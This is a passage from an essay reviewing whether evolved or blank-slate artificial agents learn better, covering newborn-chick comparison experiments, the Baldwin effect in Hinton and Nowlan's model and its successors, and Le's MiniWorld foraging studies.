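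They also used gradient descent at both levels and fed each trained network's weights back into the genome, which they acknowledge is a form of Lamarckian inheritance. Their work therefore shows that compact rules for skilled networks exist, but not that mutation and selection would find them. Later work has extended the approach. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a version in which the genome stores a probability distribution for each weight. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026), recurrent networks built from a compressed description performed as well as directly trained ones and handled larger modules and harder tasks better.

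### Chicks and machines in the same chamber

Neither argument rests on a test in which a newborn animal and a blank learner have the same experience. Such a test is impossible with most animals, because a newborn that depends on a parent sees a great deal that an experimenter can't control. But as *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (2021) explains, chicks can walk on their first day and need no parental care, so an experimenter can control everything they see from the start.

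Justin Wood, who leads much of this work at Indiana, published the original chick experiment in 2013. Chicks hatched in darkness, and each then lived alone in a white chamber with a screen at each end. For a week, the only object it saw was a virtual shape on one of the screens, rocking back and forth through 60 degrees every six seconds. Young chicks become attached to the first conspicuous object they see and try to stay near it, which biologists call imprinting.

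In the second week, Wood tested what the chicks had learned. One screen showed the familiar object, and the other was either blank or showed an unfamiliar object of the same size and colour. The familiar object now appeared from twelve ranges of viewpoint, eleven of them new, while the unfamiliar one always appeared from the range the chick had grown up with. In most trials with two objects, the unfamiliar object was therefore more similar, pixel for pixel, to what the chick had seen before, so a chick that matched images would go to the wrong screen.

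Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, built a copy of the chamber in a video game engine and raised artificial agents there. Each agent had a camera that delivered images of 96 × 96 pixels, and could move forwards or backwards, turn or stay still. Its network began with random weights and processed each image through two convolutional layers. Nothing in the chamber gave it a reward. Instead, it rewarded itself for novelty in one of three ways:

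- Intrinsic Curiosity paid the agent according to how well it could predict what it would see after its next action, with more for surprises.
- Random Network Distillation used a second network with fixed random weights, and paid more for images whose output from that network the agent could not yet predict.
- Contrastive Curiosity paid more for images that the agent's network encoded as unlike earlier ones.

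The researchers trained 26 machines for each combination of reward and rearing condition, or 312 in all. The four rearing conditions used two objects, each seen from the front or the side. Each machine learned for a million time steps. The researchers then froze its weights, as a chick's attachment becomes fixed after its first few days, and gave it 480 test trials.

| Measure | Chicks | Machines |
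|---|---|---|
| Average time by the imprinted object, with the other screen blank | 88% | 59% |
| Individuals that imprinted | 100% | 37% |
| Individuals that recognised the object from new views | 87% | 5% |

On the first measure, Intrinsic Curiosity scored 67 per cent and Random Network Distillation 59, while Contrastive Curiosity was at chance (50 per cent). On the recognition test, 21 per cent of the machines preferred the unfamiliar object, as an image-matcher would. The machines differed greatly from one another even though they had the same design and lived in the same simple world, whereas nearly all the chicks ended up with the same behaviour. Pak and colleagues suggest that biological development may be distinctive in restricting what a whole population learns.

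The chicks recognised the object, so the chamber evidently contained enough information to do so, yet the blank machines mostly failed. Inherited structure is an obvious explanation for the gap, but the two groups also differed in body, brain size, learning rule and motivation, and any of these could have caused it. The experiment lacks the control that would isolate inheritance, a chick's brain with its initial connections scrambled.

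### Giving the machines the right goal

Motivation is an obvious possible explanation. A chick seeks out an object because it is familiar, while the curiosity algorithms reward an agent for finding something new. Curiosity is therefore an odd substitute for attachment, although it can produce something like imprinting in an empty white room, where a moving shape may be the most interesting thing to watch.

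Garimella, Pak and colleagues (2024), in *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation*, gave their agents a more suitable goal. At each step, an agent's reward was the share of its field of view that the familiar object filled. All the agents with the basic three-layer visual network now learned to approach the object. Much of the difference in imprinting between chicks and the earlier machines therefore seems to come from a goal that chicks inherit and those machines lacked.

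The goal did not give the agents the chicks' ability to recognise objects. In this experiment, each subject grew up with one object rotating in front of one background picture, and then had to recognise the object against other backgrounds. Because the object and background always appeared together during rearing, a learner that relied only on which things appear together would have no reason to separate them. All the chicks separated them, but none of the artificial agents did, although the researchers tried several kinds of network. When the familiar object and a second object appeared on new backgrounds, the basic agents chose between them at random.

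The segmentation result is the better evidence for nativists, because these agents failed even though their goal worked. It suggests that chicks start with a tendency to treat an object as distinct from its surroundings, or at least with a learning rule that soon leads them to do so.

### Learning to see from a single object

Recognition from new views was much easier for machines that did not have to act. For *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) moved a camera around the virtual chamber and collected 80,000 images for each rearing condition. They used these images to train transformers, which are networks that learn which parts of an image to relate to one another and have no built-in assumption about spatial layout.

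Their main method, ViT-CoT, needs no labels. It relies on the fact that images seen within 300 milliseconds of each other usually show the same thing. For the image at time t, training reduces

loss = −log { [exp(s(t, t+1)/τ) + exp(s(t, t+2)/τ)] / Σₖ exp(s(t, k)/τ) },

where s(t, k) measures how similarly the network encodes images t and k, the sum runs over the other images in the batch, and τ is a constant, set to 0.5. The loss falls when the network encodes the next two images more like the present one and the rest less like it. As the object turns, its different views come to have similar codes.

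The researchers then froze the network and trained a simple classifier to tell the two objects apart using the network's codes. They tested the classifier on views it had not seen. The transformers did about as well as the chicks, or better. Convolutional networks trained on the same principle beat ViT-CoT by 7.3 per cent and a second kind of transformer by 19.6 per cent, perhaps because of their built-in spatial structure. That structure seems to help with this task but not to be necessary for it.

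In a larger study, *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) measured the contribution of inherited structure by testing convolutional networks before and after training.

| Convolutional network | Untrained | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, learning from successive views | 52.5% | 77.2% |
| 10 layers, learning from altered copies of single images | 60.1% | 88.9% |
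| 34 layers, learning from altered copies of single images | 76.1% | About 80% |

With random weights and no experience, the deepest network scored 76.1 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for chance, purely because of how its designers had arranged its connections. The shallower networks started with lower scores and gained more from learning, and the ten-layer network finished ahead. In this case, built-in structure and learning could largely replace each other.

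In 2013, Wood inferred from the chicks' success that the ability to recognise objects from any view is part of the newborn brain. He and his colleagues revise that conclusion in this paper. Because networks that start without this ability can acquire it from what the chicks saw, they propose that newborns need only "generic temporal learning machinery". The later evidence therefore favours the empiricists on recognition from new views.

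One qualification is that the simple classifier learned from labelled examples of both objects, usually from eleven of the twelve viewpoint ranges, while a chick had no labels. The researchers therefore also trained networks to reconstruct images of the familiar object without labels. On average, these networks reconstructed the unfamiliar object less accurately, as expected if they recognised the familiar one, though the difference was not statistically significant for the largest transformer.

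The networks also got more practice than the number of images suggests. At ten images a second, 80,000 images correspond to a little over two waking hours, but training went through them a hundred times, for a total of eight million presentations. The researchers estimate that a newborn sees about three million images in its first week. The best network levelled off at about 20,000 images, or two million presentations, so the totals are at least comparable.

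Most importantly, these networks only watched, while a program moved the camera and kept it pointed at the object much of the time. The machines in the earlier experiment had to find their own views and turn recognition into movement. Pak and colleagues therefore attribute those machines' failure to memory, decision-making or action rather than vision. The machines' two-layer encoder could also have contributed, because the smallest convolutional network in the 2024 study had four layers. The gap between 87 and 5 per cent probably reflects those particular machines more than blank-slate learning in general.

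In *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish*, artificial fish raised in virtual tanks with reinforcement learning and curiosity rewards came to gather in groups and to prefer fish like those they had grown up with, as real fish do. A general learning method was enough to produce this social behaviour, which counts against the need for a special inborn social system.

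### Experience before birth

Even a chick that hatches in darkness has already had activity in its visual system. Before an animal first sees, waves of spontaneous activity pass across its retina and into the brain. Neighbouring cells fire together in these waves, much as they do when an edge or surface moves across the eye, and the developing brain can adjust its connections in response.

Pandey and colleagues speculate that this activity turns a general-purpose network into one with a convolutional layout before birth. They point out that general networks can learn such a layout from data with suitable local patterns. Other researchers have simulated networks that grow from a single cell and come to resemble convolutional ones, using retinal waves and a rule that strengthens or weakens connections based on the timing of the cells' signals.

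Prenatal activity is therefore a third possible source of structure, alongside wiring that genes specify directly and experience of the outside world. It is hard to classify as inherited or learned. A nativist can count the waves as inherited because they carry no information about the particular world outside, and evolution presumably shaped the tissue that produces them. An empiricist can reply that the brain learns from them with the same rule it uses later.

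Marcus cites experiments in which the basic structure of the newborn brain formed even without signals passing between neurons. Genes evidently produce this structure without any neural activity to learn from, though it may not be enough for a working visual system.

A randomly initialised network is therefore a poor stand-in for a newly hatched chick. The 2024 paper suggests training networks on simulated retinal waves before they enter the virtual chamber. An evolved artificial agent could similarly inherit a small program that generates training data for its network, so its genome would not need to store the resulting weights.

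### What chicks need to be shown

The clearest recent result for nativists concerns object permanence, the understanding that an object still exists when out of sight. *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024) tested sixteen chicks in two experiments. The researchers took care to remove other sources of knowledge about objects, and even chose grain as food because a heap of grain does not keep a fixed shape.

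In the first experiment, chicks grew up without ever seeing one object pass behind another, yet they still searched for a hidden object in the right place. In the second, chicks saw objects vanish behind a screen and reappear somewhere else, which real objects never do. After seeing this thousands of times, the chicks still behaved as if objects stay where they disappear. A learner that simply adapted to its surroundings should have come to expect the objects to reappear elsewhere. The researchers conclude that object permanence develops before hatching.

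Eight chicks per experiment is a small sample, although the automated chambers collect a great deal of data from each bird. The ability also depends on some experience. According to Pandey and colleagues' review of earlier work, chicks develop object permanence only if they have seen objects move slowly and smoothly. They seem to inherit a readiness to conclude from ordinary motion that objects persist when out of sight, and to keep that conclusion despite contrary evidence.

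Other abilities depend more on what a chick sees. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, chicks reared with solid-looking objects learned to recognise them, but chicks failed to recognise line drawings of the same objects. This favours the empiricists, because a chick with an innate concept of shape should have needed only the outlines. Pandey, Wood and Wood ran the same experiment on artificial networks in *Common visual learning constraints in transformers and newborn brains* and report that the networks share the chicks' limitations.

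The group has moved away from the view that evolution contributes inborn knowledge of objects. In a more recent account of the work, Samantha Wood says that perceptual and cognitive abilities can emerge from flexible, general-purpose networks combined with "structured, domain-optimized bodies". On this view, a chick's head start would come largely from its eyes, its legs and the way it moves its head, which determine the input its brain learns from.

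## The case that evolution and learning need each other

In Samantha Wood's account of the chicks, evolution supplies a suitable body and learning accounts for most of the rest. Supporters of the third position extend this division of labour. They think evolution should produce a good learner that then finds the solution, because each process compensates for a weakness in the other. Evolution compares many very different agents but gets only one score for each life. Learning uses what happens during a life, though it usually makes only small changes to the agent's starting point. In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, Hinton and Nowlan (1987) argue that a search combining the two often does much better than either alone, and their simulation is still the standard illustration.

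### Baldwin's idea

The idea dates from 1896, when the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, C. Lloyd Morgan and H. F. Osborn arrived at it independently. According to *Dynamics of Darwinian versus Baldwinian versus Lamarckian evolution* (2023), Baldwin argued that evolution did not need Lamarckian inheritance, because intelligent animals can adapt during their lives and so improve their chances of surviving and breeding.

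Turney's *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect* gives the example of a short-necked animal that stretches to reach the leaves of a tall tree. Lamarck would have expected its offspring to be born with slightly longer necks. In Baldwin's version, they inherit only their parent's ability to stretch. Good stretchers leave more offspring, which gives the population time to evolve longer necks if being born with a longer neck is an advantage. Biologists call this replacement of a learned trait by an inherited one genetic assimilation.

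The Baldwin effect therefore has two stages. Learning spreads because it helps, and later an inherited behaviour may replace the learned one. Turney complains that computer scientists have concentrated on the benefits of learning and neglected its costs, which drive the second stage. The evidence comes mostly from simulations. Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014) wrote in *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution* that there appeared to be no clear evidence of the effect in nature.

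### A needle in a haystack

Hinton and Nowlan chose a deliberately extreme problem. A neural network has 20 possible connections and is useful only if every one is set correctly, so a network with 19 correct connections is no better than one with none. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible settings.

Each agent's genotype has 20 positions, or loci, one for each connection. Each locus holds one of three variants, or alleles. A 1 sets the connection correctly from birth, a 0 sets it incorrectly for life, and a "?" leaves a switch for the agent to set by learning. An agent learns by random guessing. It sets all its switches at random, up to 1,000 times, and stops if the whole network is correct.

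Harvey (1993), in *The Puzzle of the Persistent Question Marks*, rebuilt the model and set out its details. The population has 1,000 agents. In the first generation, each locus is "?" with probability one half, and 1 or 0 with probability one quarter each. An agent that succeeds on trial i has a fitness of

F = 1 + 19(1000 − i)/1000.

An agent born with the complete solution scores 20, and one that never finds it scores 1. Agents with higher scores are more likely to become parents. A child takes its alleles from one parent up to a random point and the rest from the other. Inheritance is Darwinian, so a parent that has learned the right setting for a switch still passes on a "?" instead of the learned setting.

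A single 0 makes success impossible. The chance that a first-generation agent has no 0s is (3/4)²⁰, or about 0.3 per cent, so only about three of the 1,000 agents can succeed.

### What half a solution is worth

In this model, a blank slate is an agent with 20 question marks. The value of an inheritance is easy to calculate. If q loci are open and the rest are correct, each trial succeeds with probability 1/2^q, so the chance of success within a lifetime is

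P(q) = 1 − (1 − 1/2^q)^1000.

The agent uses 2^q × P(q) trials on average, counting a life without success as 1,000 trials, and each trial lowers its fitness by 0.019 points.

| Loci correct at birth | Loci left open | Chance of success in a lifetime | Average trials used | Expected fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.1% | Almost 1,000 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 15 | 3% | 985 | 1.29 |
| 8 | 12 | 22% | 887 | 3.14 |
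| 10 | 10 | 62% | 639 | 7.87 |
| 12 | 8 | 98% | 251 | 15.23 |
| 15 | 5 | Almost 100% | 32 | 19.39 |
| 19 | 1 | Almost 100% | 2 | 19.96 |
| 20 | 0 | Born with the solution | 0 | 20 |

An agent that inherits half the solution must still find the other half itself, but it is about 650 times as likely to succeed as a blank slate. Each correct gene halves the number of combinations left to try, and ten correct genes make the problem small enough to solve in one lifetime. In a population of only blank slates, about one agent per generation would find the answer by luck, but the population would never improve because that agent's children would be blank again.

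An inheritance can also be harmful. An agent with 19 correct genes and one wrong one has no chance of success, whereas a blank slate has a small chance. Turney makes the same point about inductive bias, that a strong bias is best when it is correct and a weak one is safer otherwise.

The table also shows how evolution reaches the answer. Without learning, an agent with 19 correct genes leaves no more offspring than one with none, so selection cannot favor it. Once agents can learn, fitness rises with each correct gene. Houghton (2024) writes in *Cooperation as well as learning* that learning gives value to a partial set of genes, which would otherwise be useless. Hinton and Nowlan compare this to searching for a needle in a haystack while someone tells you when you are getting close.

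In Harvey's runs, successful agents typically appeared between the fifth and fifteenth generations and had almost twenty times the fitness of their neighbours. The successful agents' genes spread so fast that the wrong alleles soon disappeared. Hinton and Nowlan got the same result. Their evolving population never solved the problem without learning.

### What the model takes for granted

Fifty generations of 1,000 agents make 50,000 lives, far fewer than the million or so combinations. But each agent can make 1,000 guesses, so the first generation alone makes about a million. Learning moves most of the guesses from the birth of new agents into the lives of existing ones, without reducing their number. Hinton and Nowlan's case for efficiency therefore depends on a learning trial using far fewer resources than a life. That is plausible for an animal, but a simulated life consists of little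 except learning steps, so an experimenter has to count the computing time they take.

The benefit of combining evolution and learning also depends on the all-or-nothing reward. If the agent were told after each trial how many switches were right, a blank slate could change one switch at a time and finish within 21 trials, for a fitness of about 19.6. Inherited settings would add almost nothing, and evolution alone could also approach the answer one gene at a time. Hinton and Nowlan acknowledge that the effect matters only where the search would be hard without learning. Foraging lies between these extremes, because a forager that reaches some food gets a graded score, while one that never comes near any gets no guidance.

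The agents must also be able to recognise the right network when they find it. Hinton and Nowlan grant in a footnote that this ability has to exist before the Baldwin effect can begin. The designer supplied this ability, as with the empiricists' reward.

### Whether evolution could have managed alone

Hinton and Nowlan argued that evolution without learning should fail even if a perfect agent appeared by chance, because mating would break up the agent's genes and leave it with fewer than one perfect child on average. The biologist John Maynard Smith repeated the argument the same year.

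Santos and colleagues found a mistake in it. Suppose a perfect agent mates with one whose genes are random 0s and 1s, and passes on everything up to the crossover point. The child is perfect only if the partner's remaining genes are all 1s, which has a probability of one half if one gene remains, one quarter if two remain, and so on. Averaged over the 19 possible crossover points, this gives

(1/19)(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) ≈ 1/19.

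A perfect agent has a fitness of 20, so it averages about 20 matings and 20/19 perfect children, which is just enough above one for the genotype to spread. In simulations without learning that began with 0 and 1 equally common, the correct genotype took over in 14 of 100 populations, each time within 150 generations.

In a later paper, *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, Fontanari and Santos (2017) used the original starting mixture, in which half the alleles are question marks. With learning, the correct genotype took over in 16.7 per cent of runs. They estimate the chance without learning at about one in ten million, so learning appears to improve the odds more than a millionfold.

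Much of that gap comes from the starting mixture. A question mark is useless to an agent that cannot learn, so only a quarter of the alleles in the non-learning population were useful at the start. When the non-learners began with equal numbers of 0s and 1s, they succeeded in 14 per cent of runs, almost as often as the learners. Fontanari and Santos find that learning lowers the odds of success when question marks are rare at the start.

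Learning more clearly improves adult performance. Most populations without learning never find the answer and stay at the minimum fitness. In each of Harvey's 20 runs with learning, 6 to 20 per cent of the alleles were still question marks after 500 generations, an average of one to four per agent. An agent with four open loci needs 16 trials on average, which leaves its fitness at 19.7. Evolution had produced very good learners, but few populations of agents born with the whole solution.

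### Whether learned behaviour becomes innate

Fontanari and Santos argue that Hinton and Nowlan never demonstrated the second stage of the Baldwin effect, in which learned behaviour becomes innate. For that to happen, the question marks have to disappear along with the wrong alleles. In Hinton and Nowlan's graph, the wrong alleles disappeared but question marks remained common. This is evidence that selection favours the ability to learn, which is unsurprising.

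To measure how often that happens, Fontanari and Santos ran the model between 100,000 and 100 million times for each setting and followed each successful population until all its members were identical. With Hinton and Nowlan's numbers, the behaviour became fully innate in one run in six, after an average of 2,026 generations. In one of the failures, every agent had a question mark at the same locus by generation 91. The model has no mutation, so the correct allele could never return.

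Hinton and Nowlan's explanation for the surviving question marks was weak selection. An agent with one open locus needs only two trials on average, so closing that locus raises its fitness from 19.96 to 20, a gain of about 0.2 per cent. Harvey shows that this is only part of the answer. In a finite population, the frequency of an allele wanders by chance from one generation to the next, which biologists call genetic drift, and it can reach 100 per cent even if the allele is slightly harmful. Whether selection can prevent this depends on the size of 2sN, where N is the population size and

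s = [F(q − 1) − F(q)]/F(q)

is the relative gain from closing one more locus. Drift dominates when 2sN is well below 1. For the last open locus, 2sN is 2 × 0.0019 × 1,000 = 3.8, so the correct allele should usually win. Yet one of Harvey's 20 populations kept question marks at four loci, where 2sN is about 15.

Harvey traces the discrepancy to the first successful agent. It has so many more offspring than the others that, within about ten generations, half or more of the population's genes typically descend from it. Whatever question marks it happened to carry spread along with its correct genes, an effect known as hitch-hiking. By the time most agents are successful and selection has weakened, these question marks are already very common, and drift does the rest. At the end of 500 generations, 19 of the 20 populations had at least one locus at which every agent carried a question mark. (Harvey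 could not explain why the question marks in Hinton and Nowlan's graph levelled off much higher, at about 45 per cent.)

The plasticity that remains in this model was therefore inherited by chance. The target never changed, so staying flexible had no benefit. Finding that evolved foragers still learn part of their behaviour does not by itself show that selection preserved the learning because it was useful.

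Easy learning also reduces the chance that a behaviour will become innate. Fontanari and Santos found that the best limit for making a behaviour innate with 20 loci was about 256 trials (2⁸), rather than 1,000. With fewer trials, too few agents succeed for selection to have much effect, and with more, learning is so easy that agents with a few question marks do almost as well as perfect ones. When the researchers let agents inherit different limits, selection favoured high ones, even though these made the behaviour less likely to become innate. The fitness formula favours high limits because it gives an agent with a higher limit a higher score for the same number of guesses.

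### How learning hides inherited differences

Selection can act on an inherited difference only if that difference affects how many offspring agents leave. Learning can remove that effect by bringing agents with good and bad starting points to the same level of performance. Giles Mayley, who studied this in the 1990s, called it the hiding effect.

Suppose ability runs from 0 to 1, and learning closes a fixed share λ of the gap between an agent's ability at birth, a, and perfection. Its adult ability is

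a + λ(1 − a),

and the difference between two adults is only (1 − λ) times the difference at birth. If λ is 0.9, agents born with abilities of 0.4 and 0.6 grow up to have 0.94 and 0.96. If only adult ability counts, the better-born agent's advantage falls from 50 per cent to about 2 per cent, and selection for better genes slows down accordingly.

Hinton and Nowlan's model shows both this effect and its opposite. Going from ten to eleven correct genes raises expected fitness by 48 per cent with learning but makes no difference without it, so learning creates a fitness difference on which selection can act. Near the target, learning reduces fitness differences. An agent with 20 correct genes is 20 times as fit as one with 18 without learning, but only 0.4 per cent fitter with it. The same learning rule can therefore speed evolution up when the population is far from a solution and slow it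 down later.

Learning can only partly hide differences in agents' starting points from selection, because learning has drawbacks. As Zador's two species illustrate, agents that end up equally capable can still differ in fitness if one of them started out worse. Turney lists energy use, unreliable experience and danger among these drawbacks, and gives the example of an animal that is better off avoiding snakes by instinct than by trial and error. According to *Distributed Representations Accelerate Evolution of Adaptive Behaviours*, genetic assimilation is more likely when the drawbacks of learning are large, and may not happen at all when they are small enough. *Embodied intelligence via learning and evolution* applies the same reasoning to simulated bodies, where selection can favour genes that make walking quicker to learn.

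The effect of learning on evolution also depends on what agents can learn. *How learning can change the course of evolution* simulated agents in a cyclical environment. Agents that could change only their actions assimilated an inherited aptitude faster than agents that could not learn. Agents that could also improve their skill assimilated it more slowly. The hiding effect would explain this difference, since practice can make up for a poor inherited aptitude.

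### When evolution comes to depend on the learner

The most extensive recent measurements come from genetic programming, in which evolution works on small computer programs instead of network weights. In *Relocating Nonlinearity*, Le (2026) gave each program eight inputs, each +1 or −1. The program combined them into a single number, and a separate learner tried to predict the right answer from that number. Le trained a new learner for every program and did not pass on what it learned to the program's offspring, as in Darwinian inheritance.

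The main task was parity, which means multiplying a chosen set of the inputs together. With four relevant inputs, a program could solve the task by itself by computing x₁x₂x₃x₄. It could also compute x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄, which is easier to evolve. The sum has five possible values, and the right answer alternates between +1 and −1 as the sum increases, so a learner needs only a five-row table to convert the sum into the answer.

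Evolution and learning needed each other here. With six relevant inputs, evolution alone never solved the task in 30 runs. A random forest, a learner that combines many decision trees, was right on only 11 per cent of unseen cases when working from the raw inputs. Together, evolution and learning solved the task perfectly in 19 runs. However, a small neural network did better alone than the random forest, scoring 72 per cent from the raw inputs.

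But the programs did not take over what the learner supplied. In each generation, Le measured the best program's accuracy with and without its learner. On parity with four inputs, the program's accuracy with the forest rose from 71 to 100 per cent over 100 generations, while its accuracy alone fell from 71 to 39 per cent, which is worse than guessing. Assimilation occurred in only four of 63 combinations of task and method, and three of those four had no learner, so their performance was innate by definition. In 44 of the 63, the gap between innate and learned performance widened.

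Learning itself did not reduce fitness in these experiments, since fitness depended only on the final prediction error. A program that could solve the task without learning therefore had no advantage over one that needed its learner. A hundred generations is also short compared with the 2,026 that Fontanari and Santos measured, though more generations would help only if the trend reversed.

The most powerful learner did not always hide the most differences between evolved programs from selection. On the easiest parity task, 27 per cent of runs with a forest ended with a program that needed no learner, compared with 3 per cent of runs with simple linear regression. Le's explanation is that a linear learner can rescale and shift a program's output, so every rescaled version of the right answer gets a perfect score and selection does not favour the exact one. How much learning hides therefore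 depends on how many different starting programs the learner can correct.

This dependence may not matter to an engineer who cares only about the finished agent, but it would matter to a newborn forager that has to eat before it has learned anything. Selection for adult performance could leave such an agent less competent at birth than its distant ancestors, even as the adults improve over generations.

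### When the combination helps

Pagliuca (2023), in *Learning and evolution: factors influencing an effective combination*, cites thirteen works in which learning sped up evolution and nine in which it gave no advantage. He criticises most of these works for using trivial problems and ignoring how much computation they required. In his own experiments, he gave every method the same computational budget and counted each learning trial against it.

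Pagliuca compared an evolutionary algorithm with hill-climbing, which makes a random change to a solution and keeps it if the result is no worse. A third method applied hill-climbing to the agents that evolution had selected. The tasks were to design a logic circuit that computes the parity of five bits and to balance two poles on a moving cart. In some conditions, he added random noise to the fitness scores.

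| Task | Evolution alone | Hill-climbing alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity circuit | 0.974 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Parity circuit, noisy scores | 0.983 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Two poles | 0.996 | 0.891 | 0.991 |
| Two poles, noisy scores | 0.840 | 0.584 | 0.950 |
| Two poles, random starting positions | 0.903 | 0.614 | 0.939 |

Combining evolution with hill-climbing scored clearly higher than either method alone only on the noisy pole task. On the other tasks it roughly matched the better method, although on the parity circuit without noise it needed only about 5.4 million evaluation steps, compared with 8.8 million for hill-climbing and 57.7 million for evolution. Pagliuca thinks noise helps because agents sometimes keep a harmful change that later leads to a better solution. The combination is also a safe choice when nobody knows in advance which method will suit the problem, since hill-climbing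 did better than evolution on the circuit but worse on the poles.

However, his learners passed their improvements on to their offspring. He points out that this is Lamarckian inheritance and that the results may not hold when learning affects only the individual. In *A Fresh Look at Lamarckian Evolution and the Baldwin Effect*, Benito, Lutzeyer and Doerr (2026) found that on two families of graph problems, evolution worked better with lifetime improvement than without it, whether or not offspring inherited the improvements. They also proved that on an artificial problem built from misleading blocks, not passing on the improvements becomes the faster method as the blocks get longer.

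None of these tasks involves an agent whose behaviour determines what it has a chance to learn. According to *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026), most computational studies of the Baldwin effect still use simple strings of genes and a target that changes slowly or not at all. The paper also warns that letting evolution set some layers of a network and learning set the others does not alone demonstrate the effect. To demonstrate it in foragers, an experimenter would have to test newborns in every generation before they had learned anything, as Le did with programs, and find that their performance was getting closer to that of adults over the generations.

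## Whether evolved foragers beat blank-slate foragers

Le's two 2019 MiniWorld studies include all three populations of the standard experiment, so they directly compare foragers born with evolved weights to foragers born with random ones. The evolved learners won on every map. However, the blank-slate agents had no goal, either inherited or supplied by a designer, so the result is weaker evidence about learning from scratch than it first seems.

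### The MiniWorld experiments

MiniWorld is a square of 640 by 640 units. Its opposite edges join, so an agent that leaves on the right comes back in on the left. In the first study, Le put 20 agents and 50 pieces of food into this world, all of them squares ten units wide. An agent eats a piece of food by bumping into it, and a new piece appears elsewhere in the same patch, which keeps the supply constant. The agents compete for the food.

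Every agent starts within 40 units of the middle of the top left quarter and faces right. On map A, the food lies in a square patch in the top right quarter, straight ahead of the newborn agents. On map B, the patch is in the bottom right quarter. The three on-off sensors cover only a 90-degree wedge in front of the agent, so they don't detect food to the side or behind.

The learning agents have a network in two parts. The action module is the small network described earlier. The reinforcement module receives the same sensor readings and has its own ten hidden units and three outputs. If y(x) stands for the action module's outputs when the sensors read x, and r(x) for the reinforcement module's, the error at each step is

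r(x) − y(x),

and backpropagation adjusts the action module to shrink it. The reinforcement module's weights stay fixed throughout life, so it acts as an internal teacher. Neither module receives any signal when the agent eats.

Le ran each population for 100 generations of 5,000 steps and averaged the results over 30 independent runs. Agents that evolved without learning had only an action module. The evolved learners inherited the weights of both modules, while the blank-slate learners received new random weights for both.

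In the second study, Le added poison. The world now held 60 items, and an agent gained a point of energy for each piece of food and lost one for each piece of poison. Four extra sensors gave the colour of an item in view as four digits. Food was 1110 or 1101 and poison was 0111 or 1011, so an agent could tell them apart by checking whether the first two digits were both 1. Agents could turn 20 degrees either way, go forward at double speed, reverse or stop. Le used four maps, which differed in where the agents started and where the poison was.

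The first paper puts 20 agents in the world but has each round of reproduction create 100 offspring, without explaining which of them live. Its totals fit a population of 20, since it equates a gain of 40 items per agent with about 800 for the group. The second paper also gives 20 offspring. The first paper sets the range of vision at 4 units, but with bodies ten units wide, an agent would touch its food before seeing it. The second paper's figure of 40 is probably right for both.

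### Results on each map

| Study and map | What lies straight ahead at birth | Evolution with learning | Evolution alone | Blank-slate learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study, A | Food | Highest | About 40 items lower per agent | No better than evolution alone |
| First study, B | Nothing | Highest | Zero | Slightly above zero |
| Second study, A | Food | Highest | About 40 points lower per agent | Average near zero, best agent no better than the best from evolution alone |
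| Second study, B | Poison | Highest, by a smaller margin | Above zero | Average near zero, best agent no better than the best from evolution alone |
| Second study, C and D | Nothing | Highest | Zero | Average near zero, best agent slightly above |

Le reports that the evolved learners beat each of the other populations by a statistically significant margin. On map A, the best evolved learners also beat the best agents from evolution alone, by about 40 items in the first study and 60 points in the second.

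Blank-slate learners beat agents that evolved but did not learn only where those agents ate nothing. The blank-slate learners' near-zero averages in the second study are hard to interpret. Le takes them as a sign that the learners could not tell food from poison, but an agent that never finds either also scores zero. On maps C and D, many of the blank-slate learners probably found neither.

Le concludes that evolution predisposed the agents to learn, so that they learned faster and better than blank slates. The papers report only totals for whole lifetimes, with no curves of performance within a life, so the data cannot show how fast the agents learned. The first paper's title also mentions the Baldwin effect, but Le did not run the tests on untrained newborns that would demonstrate it.

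### Why evolution alone ate nothing

Le says the agents without learning scored zero because they could not change the behaviour they were born with. Neither paper says so, but the published settings support the stronger conclusion that no set of fixed weights could have scored any points on these maps.

When nothing is in view, all the sensors read zero. A network with fixed weights and no memory then produces the same outputs at every step, so the agent repeats one move until something comes into view. Suppose that the move is a turn. In the first study, an agent that turns 9 degrees and moves one unit at every step is back where it began after 40 steps. It has gone round a circle with a radius of

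1/(2 sin 4.5°) ≈ 6.4 units,

and it stays on that circle for life.

If the repeated move is to go forward, the agent travels along a horizontal line. It covers 10,000 units in its lifetime, more than 15 laps of the world. On map A, each lap passes through the food patch, so the agent can eat well without ever steering. On map B, the line stays at least 200 units from the patch. Because the world's edges are joined, this is the greatest possible distance, whether it is measured upward or downward.

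The same reasoning covers maps C and D, where the line passes between the food and the poison and may come within 40 units of either. Agents can see 40 units away, but an item 40 units to the side falls inside the 90-degree wedge only when it is at least 57 units away, which is out of range. Map B of the second study is different because the agents run into poison. This changes their sensor readings, which can make them turn, so selection can act on differences in how they respond.

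Every agent scored zero, so selection could not favour any of them, and more generations would not have helped. The agents therefore failed because they combined a fixed network that had no memory with a start in an empty area. Agents that sometimes moved at random could have found the food, and evolution might then have improved on them without any lifetime learning.

### How learners could leave the line

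Le suggests that learning made the agents' movements more random at first, and that a few reached the food by luck. But learning in an empty area involves no randomness. The sensors keep reading zero, so the reinforcement module keeps producing the same targets, and the action module's outputs move steadily towards them.

That steady movement toward the targets can still change an agent's course. For example, with nothing in view, an agent's action module might give 0.7 for turning left, 0.5 for going forward and 0.3 for turning right, while its reinforcement module gives targets of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.3. The agent circles at first. As the action module's outputs approach the targets, the value for going forward overtakes the value for turning left, and the agent leaves the circle in whatever direction it is facing. Because the edges of the world join, a slanting course will usually cross the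 food patch eventually.

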